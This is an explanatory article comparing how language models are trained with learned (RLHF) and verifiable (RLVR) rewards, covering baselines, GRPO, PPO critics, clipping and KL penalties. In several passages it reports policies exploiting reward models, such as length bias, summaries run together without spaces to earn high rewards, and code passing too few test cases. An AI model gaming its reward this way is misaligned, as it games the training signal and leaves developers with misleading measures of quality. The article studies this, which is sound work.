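# Do RLHF and verifiable-reward ablations disagree because of the reward? Normalization, baselines, value functions and KL control compared

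## How language models are trained on learned rewards and on verifiable rewards

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train the network to predict the next token across a large body of text. They then usually fine-tune it on example answers, so that it replies to a question instead of continuing it. In a further stage, called reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, each answer gets a score, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

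In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a second neural network trained on judgements about which of two answers is better. The method became famous with OpenAI's ChatGPT. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the score comes from a program, which might compare the final answer to a maths problem with the known solution. *Tulu 3* (2024), an account of training a family of open chat models, introduced the name RLVR, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) made the approach popular for "reasoning" models, which write out their working at length before they answer. Many developers now use both methods. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes RLHF as mostly shaping style and RLVR as a newer stage that improves performance on tasks with checkable answers.

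RLHF and RLVR share nearly all of their mathematics, but researchers studying RLHF have given different advice from those studying RLVR on how to scale the reward, whether to train a network that predicts it, and whether to penalize the model for drifting from its starting point. The difference in reward is an obvious possible explanation, but judging it requires knowing what each part of the training method does.

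### One response, many choices, one score

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ are the tokens of the response. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, based on the prompt and the tokens so far, and the sampling software draws one. In reinforcement learning, a rule that assigns these probabilities is called a policy and is usually written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ is the network's parameters. The response ends when the policy produces a special end-of-sequence token, and the reward $R(x, y)$ arrives only then. In the setup of *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026), every intermediate reward is zero.

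A training method can treat each token as an action, taken in a state that consists of the prompt plus the text so far, or it can treat the whole response as a single action, which makes the task a bandit problem. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued for the single-action view of RLHF in *Back to Basics*, on the ground that only complete responses are scored. The total reward is the same either way, but a token-level method estimates how much credit each token deserves, while a response-level method gives every token the same credit.

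### The policy gradient, and why a baseline helps

Training aims to raise the expected reward, $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)]$. For a single prompt this is a sum over all possible responses, each one's reward weighted by its probability:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y).$$

Nobody can compute that sum, because the number of possible responses is astronomical. But the derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm, so the gradient of the sum is itself an average over responses that the policy would write:

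$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[ R(x,y) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \right].$$

This is the policy gradient. To estimate it, one samples some responses, finds for each the direction in parameter space that would make it more likely, multiplies that direction by the response's reward, and averages the results. The calculation uses only the reward's value, not its derivative, so either a billion-parameter network or a ten-line script can supply it.

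Gradient estimates from individual samples are noisy. Suppose a policy chooses between answers A and B with equal probability, A earns a reward of 11 and B earns 10, and a single parameter controls the choice. Let the derivative of the log-probability be $+0.5$ for A and $-0.5$ for B. A sample of A then gives a gradient estimate of $5.5$, and a sample of B gives $-5$. The average, $0.25$, correctly shifts the policy slightly towards A. But each individual estimate is at least 20 times as large in magnitude, and its sign depends on which answer was sampled, so it takes many samples to estimate the average accurately.

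Now subtract 10.5 from both rewards. A sample of A gives $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. A sample of B gives $-0.5 \times -0.5 = 0.25$. The average has not moved and the noise has vanished. Real problems are never this tidy, but the principle is general. The number subtracted is the baseline, and it leaves the expected gradient alone because probabilities always sum to one:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[ b(x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \right] = b(x) \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b(x)\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

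The argument holds only if the baseline does not depend on the choice itself. The baseline may depend on the prompt or on anything else fixed before the choice, so when each token is a separate choice, it may depend on the preceding text.

A natural baseline is the policy's expected reward at that point. Subtracting it from the reward gives the advantage, which measures how much better than expected a response or token did. Training makes the sampled tokens more likely when the advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative. The algorithms below differ mostly in how they estimate the expected reward.

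### The RLHF loop

RLHF begins with annotators comparing two responses to the same prompt and choosing the one they prefer. Liu, Shi and Sun's (2026) survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from the public PRISM dataset. Asked about the president of South Africa, one model answered Jacob Zuma, while another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added that it is good to check the latest sources. The annotator preferred the second answer, but the record does not show whether that was because it was correct, cautious or more fully worded.

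A reward model turns many such choices into a scoring rule. It is usually a pretrained language model whose output layer developers have replaced with one that produces a single number, $r(x,y)$. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, ties scores to choices. If $y_w$ is the response the annotator preferred and $y_l$ the other one, then

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

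Training picks the parameters that make the observed choices most probable, which means maximizing the average of $\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$. A gap of one point corresponds to a 73% chance that the annotator prefers the higher-scoring response, and a gap of three points to about 95%. Adding 100 to every score leaves the predicted choices unchanged because they depend only on the gaps. Pairwise data can therefore identify only differences in reward, as Liu and colleagues point out, and a score of 2.4 is uninformative on its own.

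The policy then trains against this score. Left unchecked, it tends to drift towards text that exploits the reward model's weaknesses, so the standard objective charges for distance from a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The second term is the KL penalty. It uses Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets the price. In the usual RLHF implementation the penalty goes into the reward, token by token: each token costs $\beta \log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, and the reward model's score arrives on the last one. If the policy gives a token probability 0.4 where the reference model gave it 0.2, then with $\beta = 0.05$ the deduction is about 0.035. (Other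 ways of estimating the divergence exist, and they behave differently.)

The algorithm that most early RLHF work used for the updates is proximal policy optimization, or PPO. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed it for simulated robots and video games. Sampling is expensive, so they wanted to take several gradient steps on each batch of data. After the first step, however, the policy is no longer the one that produced the data. PPO corrects for this with the ratio between a token's probability now and its probability at sampling time, and it limits how much the policy can gain by moving that ratio:

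$$L^{\mathrm{CLIP}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\min(\rho_t A_t,\ \bar\rho_t A_t)\big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

The clipped ratio $\bar\rho_t$ equals $\rho_t$ when $\rho_t$ lies between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, and equals the nearer of those two limits otherwise. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with a positive advantage whose ratio has already risen to 1.3 contributes no gradient, because the objective is flat there. If the advantage is negative at the same ratio, the policy has moved the wrong way, and the full gradient still applies. Clipping restrains how far the policy moves from its own version a few steps earlier, while the KL penalty restrains how far it moves from the model that training started from. As Lambert notes, when each batch gets only one gradient step, the ratio is exactly 1 and clipping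 has no effect.

PPO also needs an advantage for every token, and for that it trains a critic. The critic is a value function: a second network, often about as large as the policy, that reads a partly written response and predicts the final reward. With the reward model and the reference model, that makes four networks in memory. The standard recipe for turning critic predictions into advantages is generalized advantage estimation (GAE), from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. It starts from the surprise at each token, which is the change in the critic's prediction plus any reward received there:

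$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

Here $s_t$ is the prompt with the tokens before $t$, $r_t$ is the reward at that token, and $V$ is the critic's prediction. The discount factor $\gamma$ is nearly always 1 for language models, because the score applies to the whole response and there is no reason to count early tokens for less. At $\lambda = 1$, the sum equals the reward actually obtained minus $V(s_t)$, so the critic serves only as a baseline. At $\lambda = 0$, only the first term remains, and the critic's next prediction replaces everything that happened later, a substitution called bootstrapping. This reduces noise, but errors in the critic can then bias the gradient.

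A three-token answer that receives a reward of 1 shows how much this can matter. In this example, there is no KL penalty, and the critic predicts 0.5 before the first token, 0.6 before the second and 0.2 before the third.

| Token | Critic's prediction before it | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.95 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −0.40 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
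| 3 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

With $\lambda = 0$, the update makes the second token less likely, because the critic's prediction fell from 0.6 to 0.2 after the policy wrote it. This is useful if the critic is right that the token was a mistake, which a good third token then corrected, but it discourages a good step if the critic is wrong. With $\lambda = 0.95$, which Lambert gives as a common default for language models, the second token gets an advantage almost as high as it would without bootstrapping.

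One can also do without the critic. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which Ahmadian and colleagues brought to RLHF, samples $k$ responses to the same prompt and uses the others' average reward as each one's baseline:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{k-1} \sum_{j \neq i} R_j.$$

Response $i$ is not used to compute its own baseline, so subtracting that baseline leaves the expected gradient exactly unchanged. However, this method requires more sampling and gives every token in a response the same advantage.

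### The RLVR loop

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains the policy with the same gradient as RLHF, and often the same KL penalty, but replaces the reward model with a checker. In *Tulu 3*, the checker gives a reward of 10 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. For school maths problems, it extracts the final number and compares it with the reference solution. For instruction following, a function tests whether the response meets a stated constraint. The training set had roughly 30,000 prompts, each with its own test.

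Most later work copied the recipe DeepSeek-AI used for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which it trained by reinforcement learning directly from a pretrained base model, without first fine-tuning on example answers. Each training step sampled 16 responses to each of 32 questions, 512 in all. One reward was for correctness. For maths problems, a rule checked the final answer, which the model had to put in a specified place such as a box. For competition programming, a compiler ran the code against test cases. A second, equally weighted reward was for putting the reasoning inside the required tags.

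To turn those rewards into updates, DeepSeek-AI used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, had introduced a year earlier. The group is the set of $G$ responses to one question. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

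Every token of response $i$ receives the advantage $A_i$, which enters PPO's clipped objective. There is no critic. Any KL penalty is a separate term in the loss, not part of the reward.

The group mean serves as a baseline. It includes the response's own reward, which slightly violates the rule above, but the only effect is a constant rescaling. Dividing by the standard deviation gives some questions more weight than others, depending on how much their rewards vary, and the argument that baselines leave the expected gradient unchanged does not cover this step.

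### Four answers, scored by hand

Suppose the policy writes four answers to one question and the checker scores them 1, 0, 0, 0. Subtracting the mean score of 0.25 gives the correct answer an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong answer an advantage of −0.25.

Under RLOO, the correct answer's baseline is the mean of three zeros, so its advantage is 1. Each wrong answer has a baseline of one third, the mean of 1, 0 and 0, so its advantage is −0.33. These advantages are the centred values times four thirds.

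GRPO divides the centred values by their standard deviation. The squared deviations are 0.5625 once and 0.0625 three times, which average to 0.1875, so the standard deviation is the square root of 0.1875, or 0.433. Dividing by 0.433 gives 1.73 once and −0.58 three times.

| Method | Correct answer | Each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the group mean | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| RLOO | 1 | −0.33 |
| GRPO | 1.73 | −0.58 |

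All three rows give updates in the same direction, with the same 3-to-1 ratio between the correct answer and each wrong one, so on this one question they differ only in step size. This difference matters when a batch mixes questions of different difficulty, because GRPO's divisor changes from question to question while RLOO's multiplier stays the same.

The value 1.73 comes from computing the standard deviation with a divisor of four, the size of the group. Many statistical routines divide by one less than the group size, which makes the standard deviation 0.5 and the advantages 1.5 and −0.5. Shao and colleagues write only "std", which doesn't specify the divisor, and the example code in Lambert's textbook calls a PyTorch function that uses the smaller one by default. The difference is negligible with 16 or 64 responses, but two faithful implementations of GRPO can still compute different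 updates.

If all four answers are wrong or all four are right, every method gives them zero advantage, and the policy learns nothing from the question.

### How the two kinds of reward differ

Learned and verifiable rewards differ in source, in distribution and in error.

The plainest difference is where the reward comes from. A learned reward is a statistical estimate of what a judge, human or not, would prefer. For its later, general-purpose stage, *DeepSeek-R1* had an earlier DeepSeek model compare each pair of responses four times, then trained a helpfulness reward model on 66,000 of the resulting preferences. A verifiable reward comes from a rule someone wrote, so it works only where such a rule exists. It can't be used to train a model to write letters of condolence, for example, because no script can judge whether a letter is good.

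As for distribution, a reward model produces real numbers with no natural zero. Four responses will almost always get four different scores, even when the differences between them are mostly noise. A checker typically produces two values, so a group's rewards carry no information beyond how many responses passed and which ones. Its average and its spread are then locked together: if the policy succeeds with probability $p$, the variance of the reward is $p(1-p)$, largest at one half and zero at either end. Ties are common as well. A policy that solves a question 90% of the time will get all 16 of its sampled answers right in about 19% of groups. (Adding a format reward, as DeepSeek-AI did, makes a few more values possible but does not make the reward continuous.)

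Error is the hardest difference to pin down and probably the most important. A reward model's mistakes tend to be systematic. If annotators favor longer answers, the reward model learns to reward length, and a policy trained on it learns to write longer answers. This can lead to over-optimization, in which the measured reward keeps rising after the quality it represents has stopped improving. To avoid length bias, the DeepSeek-R1 team kept preferred and rejected responses at comparable lengths. They also did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks, because they had seen policies exploit such models in large-scale training. The second reinforcement learning stage did use them, but included preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps.

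A checker that compares a number with a known solution should make errors much less often than a reward model, mainly when a correct answer is written in a form the rule does not recognize. Errors are rare when a good checker is used on a suitable task, but the definition of RLVR guarantees neither. If there are too few test cases, a wrong program that passes them will pass every time, and a policy can learn to exploit this just as it can exploit a reward model that gives longer answers higher scores.

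The choice of reward does not determine the choice of optimizer. Many papers use PPO for RLHF and GRPO for RLVR, but this pairing is a convention. Shao and colleagues introduced GRPO with a learned reward model, and argued for it partly on the grounds that comparing responses within a group suits reward models, which typically learn from comparisons. *Tulu 3* introduced RLVR using PPO with a critic. DeepSeek-R1's second stage added rule-based rewards to reward-model scores in a single run. Lambert says that all of these algorithms work with either kind of reward.

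When an RLHF paper that used PPO disagrees with an RLVR paper that used GRPO, the reward is only one possible cause, because the optimizer also differs and the response length usually does too. Shao and colleagues trained on a learned reward and capped responses at 1,024 tokens. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained on a checker with a cap of 32,768 tokens, which was raised to 65,536 later in the run.

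## What the two groups of studies tested and recommended

Advice on one setting, such as the KL penalty, comes from experiments with a particular model, reward, answer length and evaluation method. Much of the RLHF advice traces back to five studies published between 2019 and 2024, and much of the RLVR advice to DeepSeek-R1 and DAPO, a 2025 system. By 2026, many teams had adopted DAPO's changes to GRPO in some form.

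### RLHF recipes, 2019 to 2024

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI began this line of work with *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They trained a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters on two kinds of task. In one, the model continued a book excerpt for 24 tokens in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. In the other, it summarized news articles or Reddit posts in at most 75 tokens. Labelers picked the best of four candidate texts, and the team fitted a reward model to about 5,000 such choices for each style and up to 60,000 for summaries. They rescaled the reward model's scores to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on text from the starting model. They included the KL penalty in the reward, with β either fixed at 0.1 for news and 0.03 for Reddit or adjusted during training to keep the divergence near a target.

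Having people judge the results caused a problem. Labelers preferred the trained model's Reddit summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time, although the model copied whole sentences from the post 71% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers used copying as a quick way to judge accuracy.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues kept the Reddit task, supervised their labelers much more closely and collected about 65,000 comparisons. Before reinforcement learning, they trained policies with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters on human-written summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. They shifted the reward so that these reference summaries scored 0 on average, and set β to 0.05 and λ to 0.95. They gave the critic its own network, initialized as a copy of the reward model, whereas the policy and critic had shared a network in the 2019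 work. People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only supervised training.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the method from summarization to the tasks customers gave OpenAI's models. They trained versions of GPT-3 with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, starting from models fine-tuned on labelers' demonstrations. They kept most of the earlier method, including a reward shifted so that the demonstrations averaged 0, a KL penalty on each token, and a critic that started as a copy of the reward model. Their main addition was some ordinary next-token training during reinforcement learning, to limit the drop in performance on public benchmarks. Labelers preferred the largest model's answers to those of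 the original GPT-3 85% of the time.

These three papers mostly describe recipes that worked. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) tested the parts of such a recipe in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*. They mainly used a 7-billion-parameter chat model, fine-tuned on a million instructions, and a reward model for helpfulness and harmlessness. They varied how to scale and clip the reward, how to keep the policy near its starting point, and how to initialize the policy and the critic.

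They judged these tests by how stable training was. The reward kept rising even in runs whose answers people found worse, so they watched the KL divergence, the response length and the perplexity (higher when the model assigns lower probability to its own text) for signs that the policy had collapsed into a few patterns. They combined the parts that worked best into a recipe called PPO-max. It normalizes rewards using their running mean and standard deviation, clips them, adds a KL penalty, and trains the critic for a while before the policy starts to change. Human annotators and GPT-4 then compared PPO-max models with the supervised models they were trained from. On English prompts about harmful topics, the annotators preferred PPO-max 62% of the time and the supervised model 5%.

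Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, openly reproduced the 2020 Reddit work. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to write summaries of up to 53 tokens, with four random seeds for each size. They kept β at 0.05 and λ at 0.95, and clipped the probability ratio at 0.2. The paper documents 25 details, most of them inherited from OpenAI's code, and directly tests one disputed step, dividing rewards by the batch's standard deviation. GPT-3.5, the judge, preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter model to the human references nearly 80% of the time. Two of the smallest models, which had learned to run words together without spaces, earned unusually high rewards, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time.

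### RLVR recipes, 2025 and 2026

DeepSeek-R1-Zero began as a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active per token. DeepSeek-AI kept a weak KL penalty (β = 0.001) and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty applied only to drift since the last replacement. Over 10,400 steps, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

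For DeepSeek-R1 itself, the company first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of worked examples, then ran reinforcement learning with the clipping parameter ε set to 10, compared with the 0.2 typical of PPO. At 10, a token can become 11 times as likely before clipping takes effect, and clipping never limits decreases because the lower limit is negative and a ratio of probabilities can't be. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, a lower ε cut off the gradient for many tokens and hurt performance, while a higher one risked instability. The company also compared GRPO with PPO on a 16-billion-parameter model and found that PPO's result depended heavily on λ.

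Other groups had trouble reproducing these results. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports that plain GRPO took the Qwen2.5-32B base model to only 30% on AIME 2024, while DeepSeek-AI had reported 47% for the same base model. The team's own recipe reached 50%. It used 17,000 maths problems, which the team had rewritten where necessary so that every answer was an integer, and a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Each step sampled 16 answers to each of 512 problems. Each answer was capped at 20,480 tokens, with a growing penalty over the last 4,096. The accuracy figures average 32 attempts at the whole test.

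DAPO keeps GRPO's group mean and standard-deviation division, has no critic and drops the KL penalty. It also raises the upper clipping limit to 0.28 while leaving the lower one at 0.2, averages the loss over all tokens instead of answer by answer, treats overlong answers specially, and removes problems that the policy always gets right or always gets wrong. The team added these four changes one after another and measured AIME accuracy each time. This sequence tests the clipping limit but not the KL penalty, the standard-deviation division or the critic, which the team settled before the sequence began.

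By 2026 many teams were choosing from DAPO's list and adding to it. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on an open model family, describes a typical full version: GRPO without a critic, no KL penalty, a raised upper clipping limit, a loss averaged over tokens, and advantages that subtract the group mean but don't divide by the standard deviation. It also corrects for a mismatch in large training systems, where the sampling software and the training software compute slightly different probabilities for the same token.

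The selection varies by team. *MiMo* (2025), *TACLer* (2026), *Aryabhata 2* (2026) and *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) describe training without a KL penalty. *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026), a study of web agents, tests the penalty as a variable, and *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) keeps it. *MiMo*, *Selective Latent Thinking* and *Rubric Rewards* retain standard-deviation division, while *Aryabhata 2* and the web-agent study leave it out.

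The table compares the designs. The last row describes a set of update rules that teams apply to many models and tasks, so several of its cells have no single value.

| Study | Policy size (parameters) | Starting point | Reward | Longest response (tokens) | Responses per prompt | Judged by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | 774M | Pretrained or fine-tuned | Learned | 24 or 75 | 1 | People |
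| Stiennon and colleagues | 1.3B, 6.7B | Fine-tuned | Learned | 48 | 1 | People |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 1.3B to 175B | Fine-tuned | Learned | Varied with the request | 1 | People, public benchmarks |
| Zheng and colleagues | Mainly 7B | Fine-tuned | Learned | 2,048 in evaluation | 1 | Training curves, people, GPT-4 |
| Huang and colleagues | 1B to 6.9B | Fine-tuned | Learned | 53 | 1 | GPT-3.5 |
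| *DeepSeek-R1* (R1-Zero) | 671B | Pretrained | Rules | 32,768, later 65,536 | 16 | Accuracy on benchmarks |
| *DAPO* | 32B | Pretrained | Rules | 20,480 | 16 | Accuracy on AIME |
| 2026 pattern, as in *Olmo 3* | Varies | Varies | Mostly rules | Varies | Often 8 to 32 | Mostly accuracy |

### Where the advice agrees and where it conflicts

| Part | RLHF studies | RLVR studies | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
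| Reward scaling | Shift scores so that reference answers average 0; Zheng and colleagues also divide by a running standard deviation and clip | Divide by the group's standard deviation (*DeepSeek-R1*, *DAPO*) or do not divide (*Olmo 3*) | Apparent conflict |
| Baseline | The critic's prediction in all five; Ahmadian and colleagues favour the mean of the other responses | The group mean | Agreement, where RLHF researchers tested it |
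| Critic | Train one, usually starting from the reward model | Leave it out | Apparent conflict |
| Clipping | The same limit in both directions, 0.2 in Huang and colleagues | A higher upper limit (*DAPO*, *Olmo 3*) or ε = 10 (*DeepSeek-R1*) | No comparison |
| KL penalty | Keep it, with β between 0.02 and 0.1 where fixed | Keep a weak one (*DeepSeek-R1*) or none (*DAPO*, *Olmo 3*) | Apparent conflict |

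The two groups of studies disagree about reward scaling partly because they use the term for different operations. Zheng and colleagues divide every reward by a number computed from the training history, which changes the size of all updates together. GRPO's divisor differs from question to question, so it also changes how much each question counts relative to the others. The five older studies sampled one response per prompt, so they had no group from which to compute GRPO's divisor and could not have tested it. For the same reason, they are not evidence against a group-mean baseline.

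The disagreement about the critic is more direct. Stiennon and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues, and Huang and colleagues all worked on how to initialize the critic. DeepSeek-AI argued that a critic uses too much memory and can't be expected to predict the outcome of a long answer that the model may later revise. But in its own comparison, well-tuned PPO came close to GRPO, so its advice rests on computing resources and convenience as well as accuracy.

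Clipping is marked "no comparison" because the recipes update the model differently. Ziegler and colleagues and Huang and colleagues made four updates on each batch of responses, whereas DeepSeek-AI and the DAPO team divided each batch of 8,192 responses into 16 parts and made one update on each part. The number and size of the updates determine how far the probability ratio moves, so a clipping limit of 0.2 may take effect more often in one setting than in the other. Some RLVR teams also cap the contribution of tokens with negative advantages, which ordinary clipping leaves unbounded. *Selective Latent Thinking* caps it at 3 times the advantage, and *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) at 10 times.

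The two groups of studies contradict each other on the KL penalty. Zheng and colleagues call it critical to stable training, and *DAPO* calls it unnecessary for long reasoning. Yet both teams were responding to a similar symptom. Zheng and colleagues saw perplexity fall as the policy settled into a few patterns, and recommended keeping the policy closer to its starting point. *DAPO* reports that entropy, a related measure of variety, fell as the answers within a group became nearly identical, and it raises the upper clipping limit to give the policy more room to change.

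Many recent recipes omit the KL penalty, but their number is weaker evidence against the penalty than it seems, because copying a setting from earlier work doesn't test it independently. *Olmo 3* calls the omission common practice and cites earlier recipes, though it also reports that its own training stayed stable. *MiMo* and *TACLer* likewise credit earlier work. The Aryabhata 2 developers dropped the penalty because the policy and the reference model would not both fit in their two processors' memory.

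### What changed along with the reward

Among the RLHF studies, Huang and colleagues trained fine-tuned models with a learned reward, sampled one response of up to 53 tokens each time a prompt came up, and used GPT-3.5 to judge which summary was better. Among the verifiable-reward studies, the DAPO team trained a base model with a rule-based reward, sampled 16 responses per prompt of up to 20,480 tokens each, and counted correct answers. The two studies also differ in task, reinforcement learning algorithm and number of updates per batch.

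Suppose that removing the KL penalty does harm in the RLHF setup and none in the RLVR setup, and let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two effects. Even if each of the five main factors contributed separately, with no interactions, all one would know is that

$$\Delta = d_{\text{reward}} + d_{\text{length}} + d_{\text{group}} + d_{\text{start}} + d_{\text{evaluation}}.$$

This single equation has five unknowns, so the reward could account for the whole difference or for none of it. Further studies with the same two combinations of settings would only measure $\Delta$ more precisely.

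The other factors could also plausibly explain the disagreement. When Zheng and colleagues tried PPO on a model without supervised fine-tuning, its command of language deteriorated badly, while DeepSeek-AI deliberately skipped that stage and produced R1-Zero. Nobody can tell from those two runs whether the reward, model size or pretraining made the difference.

Evaluation may matter just as much. R1-Zero and the finished DeepSeek-R1 scored almost the same on AIME (77.9% and 79.8%), but they scored 24.7% and 87.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, where another model compares open-ended replies. Several stages of training separate the two models, so the gap can't be attributed to any single setting. R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English, which doesn't lower the score when a program checks only the final answer. If a KL penalty mainly preserves readable prose,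 two teams using the same reward will disagree about whether it is useful when one measures AIME accuracy and the other asks human readers.

RLHF researchers had also seen the training reward rise while quality fell, so they had a reason to judge their models by something else. RLVR researchers usually test on new questions but score the answers with the same kind of rule they used in training. A change that helps the policy exploit its reward would therefore tend to show up as a failure in an RLHF study, but it could go unnoticed in an RLVR study if the test checker had the same flaw as the training checker.

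A few recipes break the pattern. Ziegler and colleagues trained some of their summarizers directly from a pretrained model, with a learned reward. The second reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-R1 comes closer to the comparison needed, because it added learned rewards to a GRPO run and kept most of the settings from the earlier rule-based stage. But DeepSeek-AI did not report runs of that stage with a stronger KL penalty, a critic or a different way of scaling the reward. The stage therefore shows that the RLVR settings can work with a learned reward for a few hundred steps, but not whether the older RLHF settings would have worked better.

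## Three explanations for the conflicting recommendations

Two papers from March 2025 drop the KL penalty for different reasons. According to *DAPO*, a model that learns long reasoning has to move far from its starting point, so penalizing that movement makes no sense. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that the penalty keeps the policy in the region where a learned reward is accurate, which is unnecessary with a rule-based checker because its accuracy doesn't depend on how far the policy moves. Both teams set the penalty to zero before their experiments began, so neither paper tests its reason.

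Both reasons imply dropping the KL penalty for long reasoning with a checker. With a learned reward, *DAPO*'s reason still implies dropping it, but Liu, Chen and colleagues' reason implies keeping it, because theirs concerns the type of reward. *DAPO*'s concerns the training regime, meaning the response length, batch size, number of responses per prompt and starting model. A third possible explanation is that much of the conflict comes from differences in how teams compute and measure things.

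The same researchers can use more than one of these explanations. Ahmadian and colleagues reject bootstrapping because the starting model is already strong, but they call the KL penalty crucial because, without it, a policy trained on a reward model becomes less coherent.

### Reward type

Reward models are usually trained on comparisons of responses from the starting model or something close to it. As training moves the policy away from that model, the reward model has to score text unlike its training data, and its errors are likely to grow. Ziegler and colleagues tried to address this by collecting comparisons of the policy's current output throughout the run and retraining the reward model 19 times. For Reddit summaries, labelers preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time over one whose reward model was trained only on the starting model's text. On the style tasks, the two policies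 did about equally well.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the damage. Human labels are expensive, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people and trained smaller reward models on its choices. When they trained a policy against a small model, the large model's score first rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the large model's score followed

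$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ can depend on the small model's size and training data. The curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, and training past that point does harm. With a checker that is always right, the training reward and the true reward are the same thing, so they cannot come apart in this way.

The size of the gaps between learned rewards depends on the reward model and its training data, which matters for the KL penalty. At the optimum of the penalized objective, the relative probability of two responses is

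$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right).$$

Doubling every reward therefore has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Suppose two answers are equally good, but the reward model mistakenly scores one 0.1 higher. With $\beta = 0.05$, the ratio of that answer's probability to the other's becomes 7.4 times what it was under the reference model. With no penalty, the optimum gives the lower-scored answer no probability. A correct checker scores both answers the same, so their probabilities keep their original ratio under the penalty.

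*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. It treats each reward as true quality plus noise, $r_i = f_i + \varepsilon_i$, so the standard deviation within a group is roughly $\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(f) + \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)}$. If the answers are about equally good, nearly all of that is noise, and dividing by it scales the noise up to the size of real differences in quality. For example, a group with scores of 2.1, 2.0, 2.0 and 1.9 gets advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. A group with scores of 4, 2, 2 and 0 gets the same advantages, although its differences are 20 times as large.

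Binary rewards limit this effect. In a group of 16 with at least one right and one wrong answer, the standard deviation lies between 0.24 and 0.5, so division can change the relative weight of two questions by a factor of about 2 at most, or about 4 in a group of 64. A learned reward has no such limit. As this predicts, Li and colleagues report that removing the division helped with a learned reward and made little difference on maths, but their two settings also used different models and tasks.

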